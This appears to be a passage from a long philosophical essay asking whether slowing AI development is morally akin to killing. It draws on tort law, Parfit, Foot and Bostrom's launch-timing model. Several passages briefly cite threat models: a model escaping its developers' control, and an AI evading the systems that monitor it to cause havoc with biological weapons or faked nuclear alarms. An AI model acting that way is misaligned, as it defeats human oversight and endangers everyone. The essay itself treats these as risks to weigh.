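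The critic's example of the scientist is misleading in the opposite direction. Scientists who have to retire usually do so because of an age limit or a budget cut, and nobody knows what they were about to discover. But if a drug company learned that a scientist was a month away from a cure that would ruin its business, and threatened his family until he retired, the patients who died during the following year would have a serious complaint against the company, and so would the scientist. So stopping work on a cure that doesn't exist yet can wrong patients, if you know that the cure is coming and have no good reason to stop it.

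A ban on AI falls between the cases of the surgeon and the ordinary retired scientist. Legislators would use force, knowing that AI might lead to cures but not which ones or when. They would also say they had a very good reason for the ban. Barnett is right that they could not defend themselves by saying they only failed to help, but his critic is right that the patients' claim to those cures is much weaker than a patient's claim on a surgeon who has already started to operate.

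### Preventing aid in American law

The critic treated the right to sue as evidence of who has harmed whom. Barnett thought it irrelevant, though he admitted that he could not sue policymakers over a delay. This kind of evidence is weak, since courts turn away many claims for practical reasons, and not all of it favours the critic.

American law generally doesn't require a passer-by to rescue a stranger, but it does penalise people who get in the way. Courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under its section 326, anyone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving aid "necessary to prevent physical harm" is liable for the harm that follows. The next section covers people who prevent aid through carelessness when they know or should know that someone is ready to give it. The law therefore treats preventing a rescue much more severely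 than failing to attempt one. This is hard to square with Hanser's view that the two are equally wrong when other things are equal, although he could answer that people who block rescues rarely own what the victim needs.

Governments can face similar claims. In 1985 a 12-year-old boy fell into Lake Michigan, and civilian divers were ready to search for him. A deputy sheriff ordered them to stop because local policy allowed only official divers to search, and the boy died. In *Ross v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court let a claim against the deputy and the county proceed. The policy may have had a sensible purpose, such as keeping amateurs from drowning too, but the county had no other rescuers in place when it turned the civilians away.

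In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, patients tried to use the rule about preventing aid against the FDA. Abigail Burroughs had died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to obtain an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded a group that claimed a constitutional right for terminally ill patients to buy drugs that had passed only Phase 1, the first stage of human trials. The group argued, among other things, that the FDA was interfering with attempts to save their lives. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the patients 2–1 in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision 8–2 in 2007. The majority pointed out that the rule protects "necessary" aid, and that nobody had yet shown these drugs to be safe, let alone effective.

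A drug that has just finished Phase 1 typically has only an 8 to 10 per cent chance of passing both Phase 2 and Phase 3, which supports the majority on that point. The patients could fairly reply that one chance in ten is worth a lot to someone who has run out of treatments. The judges decided only what the Constitution protects, not whether the FDA's policy was wise. In 2018 Congress gave the patients part of what they wanted with the Right to Try Act, which lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some of these drugs without the FDA's permission.

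An accelerationist who brought the same complaint against an AI ban would have a weaker case than the Alliance did. The drugs the Alliance wanted already existed and had passed a first test in people. The patients who took them would also have accepted the risk for themselves, whereas a dangerous superintelligence would threaten people who never accepted the risk.

### Five ways to slow AI

These distinctions lead to different verdicts on the people an accelerationist might accuse. A researcher who resigns from an AI company because she fears what it is building withdraws only her own work. She is like the man who phones his accountant, and on McMahan's view she at most lets people die. Even that is doubtful, since the company can hire someone else. The surgeon who walks out of an operation is different because he has taken charge of a patient whom other surgeons then left to him. The researcher's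 conduct would be harder to defend if she deleted the company's files on her way out, because they aren't hers and her colleagues depend on them.

A company that holds back its own model is nearly as easy to defend. Suppose it shelves a new model because of poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company owns the model, the public isn't using it yet, and rivals can still release theirs.

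Withdrawing a model that hospitals already relied on would be more serious. McMahan would probably still call it letting die, because the company has to keep spending its own money and computing power to run the model. But a company that withdrew the model just to save money would resemble the man who takes back his net to protect the frame.

When several companies agree on limits, as Amodei wants them to, each still holds back only its own work. But if one company waits alone, a competitor may develop the cure anyway, and an agreement removes that second chance. Similarly, if two neighbours who each own a net agree to keep them indoors during a fire, neither touches the other's property, but together they ensure that nobody brings a net. Competition law draws a similar line, since a company may usually produce less by itself but may not arrange with its rivals that they all will. As long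 as every company joins freely, the agreement still looks more like withholding aid than blocking it. It becomes blocking if the members then cut off the supply of chips to a company that refuses to join.

A legislature that passes a ban does prevent other people's rescues, if AI would have led to any. The Sanders–Casar bill would threaten people with prison for work they do with their own skills and equipment. Legislators didn't provide that equipment and don't own it, so McMahan's firefighter is no help to them. (A government that merely stopped paying for AI research would be in the firefighter's position, because it would be withdrawing its own money.)

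McMahan describes two people who switch off a patient's respirator. He thinks that an enemy who sneaks into the hospital kills the patient, while a doctor acting with official sanction lets him die. Legislators, like the doctor, have an authority that the enemy lacks. In *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, Hall (2008) argues that denying people resources is morally distinct from both killing and letting die, partly because a political society may decide how to distribute resources. A legislature presumably has more right to decide who may use a data centre than a private citizen has to sabotage one. But it still needs a good reason for a ban, just as a doctor with official sanction needs one for switching off a respirator.

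A campaigner who calls for a ban can stop research only by persuading legislators, who can check her claims and refuse. She does nothing wrong by asking for a ban that would be justified. If she asks for an unjustified one, she encourages other people to do something wrong, which is usually less bad than doing it herself. But she loses this excuse if she lies to them. Someone who knows that a man is about to jump from a building, and tells a firefighter with a net that the building is empty, prevents his rescue just as she would by taking the net.

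### When a rescue would wrong someone else

Sometimes it is right to stop a rescue. Foot shows why with two stories about people in a jeep who are racing to save five others from the incoming tide. In Rescue I, they hear that one man is in danger somewhere else. They may leave him to die, because if they went to help him the five would drown. In Rescue II, the one man is trapped on the road ahead. He is in no danger except from the jeep, but the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. In both stories, carrying on means that one man dies and five live, yet Foot thinks the rescuers may carry on only in Rescue I, because there they would be allowing a fatal sequence to run its course rather than starting one.

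Foot didn't ask whether someone else may stop the driver in Rescue II, but it seems clear that they may. Suppose the driver is willing to run the man over, and a police officer parks her car across the road. She has deliberately prevented a rescue by force, and the five drown. Yet she hasn't murdered them, and she hasn't wronged them either, because they had no right to a rescue that required killing someone else. Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in her 1967 reply to Foot. She wrote that people left on a rock while a boat goes to save someone else are not injured "unless help that was owing to them was withheld".

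Another of Foot's examples is closer to AI, because making the remedy creates the danger. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff can't move. Nobody wants him to die, and his death wouldn't help the five. Foot still thinks making the gas would be wrong. If she is right, an official who stops the hospital from making it doesn't kill the five, even though they would have lived if he hadn't intervened.

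Supporters of an AI ban can use this defence only if fast development would wrong the people it endangers. Foot's trapped man is certain to die if the jeep goes on, while AI may harm nobody. An ambulance on an ordinary call also puts pedestrians at some risk, and a police officer who blocked it for that reason would be seriously at fault. So the danger from AI has to be much greater than the risks people routinely accept from one another. If the danger is tiny, Barnett's gunman is a fairer comparison than the officer.

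The ban must also reduce the danger. If a second jeep is coming along the same road and the officer can't stop it, the trapped man dies anyway, and she may have held up the first one for nothing. Supporters of a national ban face this problem if companies in another country would build the same system.

Finally, there must be no safe way to reach the five in time. If the rescuers could free the trapped man in two minutes, the officer should make them do it and then let them through. A ban that also stopped harmless medical software, or that continued after researchers learned to make advanced AI safe, would be like keeping the road closed after the man was freed, when the danger to him could no longer justify letting the five drown.

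## Knowledge, intention and shared responsibility

Even if a ban on AI would prevent rescues, the legislators who pass it are not necessarily murderers. In his draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man about to cross a desert. One person has poisoned his water, another punctures the bottle, and he dies of thirst. Parfit thought that if the second person made the hole to save him from the poison, hoping he would find an oasis in time, we should count that as trying to save his life. People who want to slow AI see themselves in much the same way. They would keep something useful from patients because they believe it is dangerous.

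But suppose the water was clean. The traveller would then have lived if everyone had left the bottle alone, and the case against the person who emptied it depends on what that person knew and wanted.

| Accusation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the death | The traveller would otherwise have lived | A toddler knocks the bottle over |
| Moral responsibility | Also acting freely, when you know or should know that the act could kill | A guide pours the water away because a careful test wrongly found poison |
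| Blame | Also having no adequate justification or excuse | A guide pours it away because of a rumour he could easily have checked |
| Murder | Also intending to kill or seriously injure | A rival pours it away so that the traveller will die |

A person can be responsible for a death without being to blame for it, although people often use "responsible" to mean "to blame". The guide who relied on the test has to answer to the traveller's widow for what he did, and he has a good answer. Legislators could likewise be responsible for the deaths a slowdown fails to prevent, even if they were right to vote for it.

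### What murder requires

In England and Wales, murder means unlawfully killing someone with intent to kill or to cause serious injury. *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, adds that the suspect's act must be a substantial cause of the death, though not necessarily the main one. It also distinguishes intent from motive. A man who poisons his dying mother to end her pain has a kind motive, but he intends to kill her. So supporters of a slowdown cannot defend themselves just by saying they mean well.

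People who slow AI can say that they don't intend anyone to die, but the law sometimes treats foresight as intention. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if the father had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords thought that standard was too low and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under its ruling, a jury may find that someone intended a result he didn't want if it was virtually certain to follow from his actions and he knew that it was.

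A legislator who thinks a ban has an even chance of delaying cures is far from virtually certain that it will cause deaths. Having millions of people at risk doesn't make it much more certain that a delay would kill at least one of them, because the main doubt is whether AI will deliver the cures at all. If it doesn't, the delay kills none of them.

Someone who slowed AI while sure that it would bring cures would be harder to defend under this rule. Even so, a government that raises the motorway speed limit can be virtually certain that more people will die, and hardly anyone calls that murder. The government acts lawfully and attacks nobody. If foreseeing deaths were enough, most decisions about roads and hospital budgets would count as murder.

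Gross negligence manslaughter is the offence closest to a careless slowdown. It requires a breach of an existing duty of care, a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would have foreseen, a resulting death, and conduct bad enough to count as a crime. A legislator who backed a ban without asking how it would affect patients might deserve similar moral criticism, but the charge would be recklessness about other people's lives, which is much weaker than a charge of murder.

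### Side effects and double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes morally between intending a harm and foreseeing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but never as a means to it. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill people living next door. Another bombs the houses to terrify the enemy into surrendering. If the residents were all away, the first pilot's plan would work just as well, but the second pilot's would fail.

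By that test, deaths from a slowdown are side effects. If doctors found the cures without advanced AI, supporters of the slowdown would welcome them, and the extra time would do just as much for safety. A drug company that lobbied for a ban so it could keep selling treatments for an incurable disease would be closer to the second pilot, because its plan depends on patients staying ill.

AI developers can use the same defence. Suppose a company trains a model that its own staff think has a small chance of escaping their control and killing people. They don't want that and would gain nothing from it. An accelerationist who denies any difference between foreseeing deaths and intending them can call a slowdown murder, but he would also have to call these developers murderers if their model killed anyone.

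The defence is incomplete in both cases. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists four conditions: the end must be justified, the means must be justified, the person must not intend the harm, and the good must be proportionate to the harm. A factory owner who dumps solvent in a river to save money doesn't want anyone to get cancer, but saving money doesn't excuse the harm. If a ten-year pause made AI hardly any safer, its supporters could not excuse the deaths by saying they never wanted anyone to die. A company that endangered millions of people to release a model a week before its rival could not use that excuse either.

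Some philosophers doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson found it strange that a pilot should have to examine his own intentions to learn whether he may drop a bomb, when the target and the casualties are the same whatever he intends. If she was right, whether a slowdown is permissible depends on its likely effects and on other people's rights, not on its supporters' intentions. But calling someone a murderer is also a judgment about the person, and that judgment depends heavily on intentions.

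### Judging a decision without hindsight

Andreessen wrote of deaths that "were preventable", as if looking back after everyone had learned what AI could have done. Nobody deciding now whether to slow AI knows that. Parfit called an act objectively wrong if it would be wrong given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if it is wrong given what the person has reason to believe. He thought blame should depend on subjective wrongness.

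He illustrated the difference with a flooded mine. Ten men are trapped together, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and we can close only one of three gates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third, because either of the others would save only five on average. We know as we close it that one man will die whom a different choice would have saved, so his death is preventable in Andreessen's sense even though nobody has murdered him.

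The mine case supports the view that only expected deaths matter when we choose between policies. On that view, uncertainty lowers the expected death toll of a slowdown but doesn't reduce it to zero. If a legislator says that nobody knows whether AI will cure anything, that is a reason to multiply the deaths by a low probability, not to ignore them.

Blame seems to require a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen and taken seriously. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that superintelligence would end all deaths, and that delaying AI by a year would delay this by a year. The delay then adds 62,000 expected deaths. That is a good reason to avoid the delay if it achieves nothing, but it would be odd to blame someone for those deaths because she dismissed such a remote possibility. So it makes sense to use expected deaths when choosing a policy, but to judge the people who chose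 it by what they could reasonably have foreseen.

Reasonable foresight is still a demanding standard, because it depends on what people should have believed. Ignorance doesn't excuse a legislator who never looked into the matter. But one who studied the evidence about trials and missing data and concluded that a slowdown would hardly delay any cures made at worst an honest mistake. Amodei and Javorsky know that evidence well and still disagree about it.

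Parfit also considered whether luck affects blame. A father who remembers that he has left the baby in the bath may feel, as he runs upstairs, that he has only been careless if the baby is fine but has done something terrible if it has drowned. Parfit thought this feeling was natural but mistaken, because what people deserve can't depend on luck. If Parfit is right, supporters of a pause won't become more or less guilty in 2040 depending on whether AI turns out to cure cancer.

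### Whether anyone can know the effects

The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that we know almost nothing about the overall effects of what we do. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Most of our actions influence who is later born, and the effects spread for centuries. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its results, but his argument also casts doubt on any claim to know that a slowdown would lead to more deaths overall.

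Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replied that many of these unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Such possibilities therefore don't affect which action has the better expected results.

Greaves thought the problem was more serious when we have some reasons to expect very good indirect effects, quite different reasons to expect very bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples was a charity that hands out bed nets. A child saved by a net may grow up to have children, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. She added that any large government policy raises the same difficulty. A slowdown does, since it might delay cures, avert a disaster or let a less careful country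 take the lead, and these possibilities aren't symmetrical.

She tentatively suggested that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of settling on one. If a slowdown does more good than harm on some of them and more harm than good on others, there may be no definite answer to whether it is permissible. That would undermine both a confident accusation of murder and a confident claim that developing AI at full speed is permissible.

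Philosophers still disagree about how far this ignorance extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *Clues for Consequentialists* that some patterns of action tend to turn out better even if we can't predict each result. These presumably include curing diseases and testing dangerous things before using them. Greaves noted that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can be just as uncertain, and most people manage to decide.

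Barnett (2026) uses the same kind of ignorance to argue against slowing AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he says that we can predict only short-term effects at all reliably, so we shouldn't sacrifice people alive today for benefits that would take billions of years to arrive. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. That is a fair objection to calculations about the distant future, but it also casts doubt on his own estimate that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, because that estimate depends on treatments nobody has invented yet. Barnett accepts that a catastrophe in the 2030s would also be a short-term effect.

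### The loss of a chance

Courts face a smaller version of this uncertainty when a doctor's delay makes a patient more likely to die, but nobody can tell whether prompt treatment would have saved him. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama told his doctor about stomach trouble for several years before tests revealed the cancer that killed him. A jury found the doctor negligent and put Matsuyama's chance of survival when the negligence began at 37.5 per cent. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded his family 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the award in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

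Under the traditional rule, the family would have received nothing for his death. A doctor who negligently destroys a 51 per cent chance of survival pays in full, because the patient was more likely than not to have lived, but one who destroys a 49 per cent chance pays nothing, however careless he was. If a hospital's negligence destroys a 40 per cent chance of survival for each of 1,000 patients, about 400 people die who would have lived, yet the hospital isn't liable for any of them. If the chance had been 60 per cent, it would pay for all 1,000 deaths, although about 400 of those patients would have died anyway. The Massachusetts rule makes it pay for the equivalent of 400 deaths in the first case and 600 in the second, which matches the number of deaths its negligence is expected to cause.

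The House of Lords went the other way in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the nine-month delay cut his chance of surviving free of disease from 42 to 25 per cent. Under the Massachusetts jury instruction *Loss of Chance* (2022), jurors subtract the second percentage from the first, so he could have claimed 17 per cent of full damages there. The Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought that losing a 45 per cent chance of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55 per cent one. That seems right, since most patients would pay a great deal to keep either.

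In the earlier worked example, a one-year AI delay added 4.65 million expected deaths, as if each of the 62 million people who die in a year had lost a 7.5 per cent chance of rescue. A rule that counts only patients who would probably have survived attributes no deaths to the delay. The raw count attributes all 62 million to it, and the proportional rule attributes 4.65 million.

However, this rule measures the harm only after somebody has shown that the doctor was negligent, so it can't be used to decide whether supporting a slowdown is negligent. The Massachusetts court also limited it to medical negligence, and the instruction requires survival figures based on data that medical experts accept, which nobody has for AI. And the rule treats the lost chance as an injury in itself, so a doctor may be liable for the lost chance or for the death, but not both. Someone who applied the rule to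 AI could accuse supporters of a slowdown of reducing patients' chances of survival, but not of killing them.

### Many hands

A slowdown usually needs many people's support, and most of them can say that it would have happened without them. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) describes five errors people make about such cases. One is to give each person an equal share of the result. Suppose that four people can save 100 lives together, but only if all four take part. Three are ready to start, and the fourth could instead save 50 other people by herself. If she thinks her share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, she will leave to save the 50, and the 100 will die. She should instead ask what difference she makes to the joint rescue, which is all 100 lives, because it fails without her.

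The second mistake Parfit described is to consider only what an act does by itself and ignore what a group of people do together. Three others are to ignore tiny chances, tiny effects and effects too small to notice. He imagined thirsty, wounded men lying in a desert and a large crowd of helpers, each with a pint of water to pour into a cart. One pint, shared among all the men, gives each only a drop. But if every helper kept his pint for that reason, the men would have nothing to drink.

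Now suppose that a legislature with 101 members votes on a one-year ban that would add 4.65 million expected deaths. The result depends on how we count and on the margin:

| | Ban passes 51–50 | Ban passes 60–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each supporter | 91,000 deaths | 77,500 deaths |
| Difference each supporter made | 4.65 million | 0 |
| Those differences added together | 237 million | 0 |

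The last row shows that we shouldn't add these differences together. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debate that someone wins by two judges' votes to one. The winner and the two judges who voted for them each make the difference to the result, but there is only one victory. Similarly, each of the 51 legislators could have prevented all 4.65 million deaths, but the total is still 4.65 million.

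Before the vote, nobody knows the margin. If each of the other 100 members is equally likely to vote either way, there is about an 8 per cent chance that they split evenly and leave the decision to the last member. Her vote for the ban would then add about 370,000 expected deaths. If each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the ban, her chance of deciding the result falls to about 1 per cent and the expected deaths to 48,000. So she can't excuse herself by saying that one vote makes no difference. But the same probability applies to any lives the ban would save. It reduces the expected losses and gains in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether she should vote for the ban.

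The same calculation applies to someone who signs an open letter, though the numbers are much smaller. If her signature raised the probability of the ban by one in ten million, it would add about half an expected death and a ten-millionth of whatever safety the ban would bring.

Sometimes people know that their own choice will not affect the result. Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. In 1984 he said that each acted wrongly because together they harmed him. By 1988 he had decided that this was a mistake, and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. Each man is to blame because he tried to kill, even if they acted independently. If they agreed to shoot, each also made it more likely that the other would. Likewise, legislators who promise each other their votes help bring about a ban, even if it later passes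 by a wide margin. But the gunmen wanted their victim dead, so the comparison doesn't show that the legislators are murderers.

One AI company acting alone may also make no difference. If it waits while another builds an equally useful model just as soon, no one dies because it waited. A company that races ahead could likewise say that its model adds no danger because a rival would have built it anyway. An accelerationist who accepts this excuse from the company that races has to accept it from the one that waits. Both excuses are often weaker than they sound, because companies watch one another, and one that speeds up or slows down may lead others to do the same.

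### Victims nobody can name

Nobody will ever be able to list the people who died because of an AI delay. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public would send money to save a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, an identified victim, but would hardly react to news that lower taxes would cause slightly more deaths among hospital patients, who are statistical victims. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found in a 2007 experiment that people gave more than twice as much to a hungry girl whose name and picture they had seen as to a cause described in statistics.

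A death is no less bad because nobody can identify the victim. A man who poisons a jar of baby food and leaves it on a supermarket shelf is a murderer if a child dies, even though he didn't know who would eat it. The police can identify that child afterwards, but nobody knows which patients a delayed cure would have saved. This makes a criminal charge hard to imagine, since the Crown Prosecution Service says that a count of murder should give the date of death, but it doesn't make the expected loss any smaller.

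The people a slowdown saves would be just as hard to name. If it prevented a catastrophe, everyone would carry on with their lives, and nobody could prove that the catastrophe would have happened. People may well overlook statistical victims on both sides, so an accelerationist who asks us to remember the nameless patients also has to consider the people a slowdown would save.

Victims who are not yet born raise a different problem. Greaves points out that a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and a policy as large as an AI slowdown would affect when many people meet and have children. A girl who dies in 2045 of a disease that AI would otherwise have cured might never have existed without the slowdown. Her death is still a reason to want the cure sooner, but in that case the slowdown didn't deprive her of a longer life. Accelerationists who accuse someone of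 killing therefore have a clearer case when they mean people who are already alive, and these include most of the people a cure in the 2030s could save.

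## The same count applied to faster AI

If slowing AI kills the people AI would have saved, then speeding it up kills, in expectation, the people this endangers. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die in a year. Suppose a company brings superintelligence forward by a year, and the chance that it kills everyone rises by one percentage point because researchers have less time to make it safe. The company has then added more expected deaths than a one-year delay would, even if every death during that year were blamed on the delay.

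Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* calls for a shutdown of AI development. One reader commented that if the risk was around 1 per cent, most people would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged. Another replied that 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million.

This symmetry objection doesn't imply that AI developers are murderers, because they can plead good intentions just as supporters of a slowdown can. But Foot's distinction between starting a threat and failing to stop one favours the supporters, because a superintelligence that turned against people would be a new threat started by its developers.

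### How much safer a delay has to make AI

A delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than its expected deaths divided by 8.3 billion. For the delays discussed earlier, the break-even points are small:

| Delay | Expected deaths it adds | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One year, raw count | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |
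| One year, worked example | 4.65 million | 0.06 points |
| Three and a half to five months | 1.4 to 1.9 million | About 0.02 points |
| Two or three days | 25,000 to 38,000 | Less than 0.0005 points |

These are reductions in risk, not levels of it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and a year of extra research leaves that chance at 30 per cent, the year has prevented no deaths. An accelerationist can therefore accept that AI is very dangerous and still oppose a slowdown that would not reduce the danger.

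Even a delay that didn't make AI safer would postpone the catastrophe, though, which has some value if we count years of life. With a 10 per cent chance of extinction, postponing superintelligence by a year gives the world's population 830 million expected years of life. In the worked example, the delay loses 140 million years if each person who dies would have lived another 30. But if AI would have stopped those people from aging, the delay loses 6.5 billion years, so it loses more than it gains unless it also makes AI safer.

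Superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this protection against the danger of using the system too early. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI is falling faster than the other dangers accumulate. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would add 8.3 million expected deaths to the 4.65 million from later cures. The break-even point would rise from 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points.

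### How large the risk is

Nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, and people who have thought hard about it disagree widely. Barnett's calculation used a risk of 2 per cent. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, or more than four billion expected deaths. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

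In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI at 75 per cent. The example covers the roughly 18 months that AI would take, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. That estimate isn't directly comparable with Irving's, because people might survive a loss of control. Bostrom thinks it's far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

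Accelerationists usually reply that the risk is negligible. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least the next three years. (The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) But he can picture an AI evading the systems that monitor it long enough to cause havoc with biological weapons, or to convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. If that could happen in year four, going faster in year one still matters, because it affects how well prepared people are.

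The reply succeeds by itself only if the risk is extremely small. If the total risk were below 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,800, removing it entirely would not make up for the 4.65 million deaths in the worked example. With the raw count, the threshold is one in 130. Barnett's 2 per cent is well above both thresholds. But a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by eight percentage points to make up for the 680 million deaths he attributed to it.

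Some accelerationists object that all such probabilities are invented. They are partly right, since no one has seen a superintelligence succeed or fail, but the chance that AI will cure aging is just as much a guess. Someone who rejects every estimate without a track record therefore can't blame any deaths on the slowdown.

Decker's better argument is that a pause might not make anyone safer. He thinks companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models and waiting when something looks risky, but only while they are ahead. If the leaders stopped now, less careful companies would catch up. The argument therefore depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer and which companies wait.

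### An operation that might kill the patient

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing makes the most careful argument that even a large risk may be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but he will die without it, and if it works he gains many healthy years.

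He takes the standpoint of people who are alive now and asks what would give them the longest lives. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If it works, they have 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the chance of failure is x, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,**

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Even on Irving's estimate, launching would give people an average of 700 years.

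The result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence cured diseases but did not stop aging, adding only 20 years to the 40, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below a third. A one-third risk is still far more than most people would accept, but it is lower than the estimates from Irving and the AI Futures Project.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and would fall to 10 per cent after five more years of research. Launching now gives people 700 years on average. On Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, waiting gives them about 1,100, even though some of them die in the meantime. Launching now would therefore be much worse than waiting, even though the risk is far below 97 per cent.

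### How long to wait

For that reason Bostrom spends most of his paper on timing. In his basic model, people face a constant risk of death, m₀, of 1/40 a year until the launch. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. Meanwhile, safety research lowers the chance of a fatal launch by a steady proportion each year, at a continuous rate r (0.69 if the risk halves every year). Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

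**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

and then launch. If the risk halves every year, that level is 3.4 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, it takes 2.6 years to get there. The formula gives these waits for other cases:

| How much the risk falls each year | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
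| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model's optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety research goes very well. But if it goes very badly, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so launching at once is optimal in the model even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

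The assumption about mortality makes waiting look worse than it is. A constant one-in-40 risk of dying each year gives people an average of 40 more years, but it also means that 2.5 per cent of them, about 207 million people, die every year. The true figure is 62 million, because most people are young or middle-aged and their deaths are decades away. For a short delay, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would happen.

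With the actual death rate of 0.75 per cent, the waits are much longer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to 4.4. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's general pattern still holds, but the case for hurrying is weaker than in his simplest model.

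He also considers people who care less about the distant future and discount each later year of life by 3 per cent. Centuries of extra life are worth much less to them now, so they should usually wait longer. On his original assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting lengthens the wait from 9 years to 11. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

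Expecting a better life after superintelligence shortens the wait instead. If that life is twice as good as life now, the wait falls from 11 years to under 7. Bostrom shows that this effect has a limit, so even a life 10,000 times as good would not always justify launching immediately. Once the expected life is good enough, people should mainly care about surviving to reach it, and they could die either because a dangerous system was launched or because they waited too long.

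Many people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. To account for this, he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and takes how much less from research in health economics. Someone this cautious would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied her remaining years by about two and a half. In the choice between superintelligence now and never, the highest risk she would accept falls from 97 per cent to 93 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, it falls from a third to 26 per cent.

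That is mild caution for a gamble with everyone's life. Researchers have mostly asked people to trade off years within an ordinary lifespan, and it is unclear how well those answers apply to a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

### Racing to the harbour

It's unrealistic to assume that safety research progresses at a steady rate, because researchers can't yet study the system that worries them most. So Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In the first, nobody has built AGI, and safety research advances at a moderate pace. In the second, AGI exists but its developers haven't fully deployed it, so researchers can study it and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, after which the easy problems run out.

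Waiting a month therefore helps most just after AGI becomes available. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. In some, people should also hurry through the first phase to reach the productive period sooner. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

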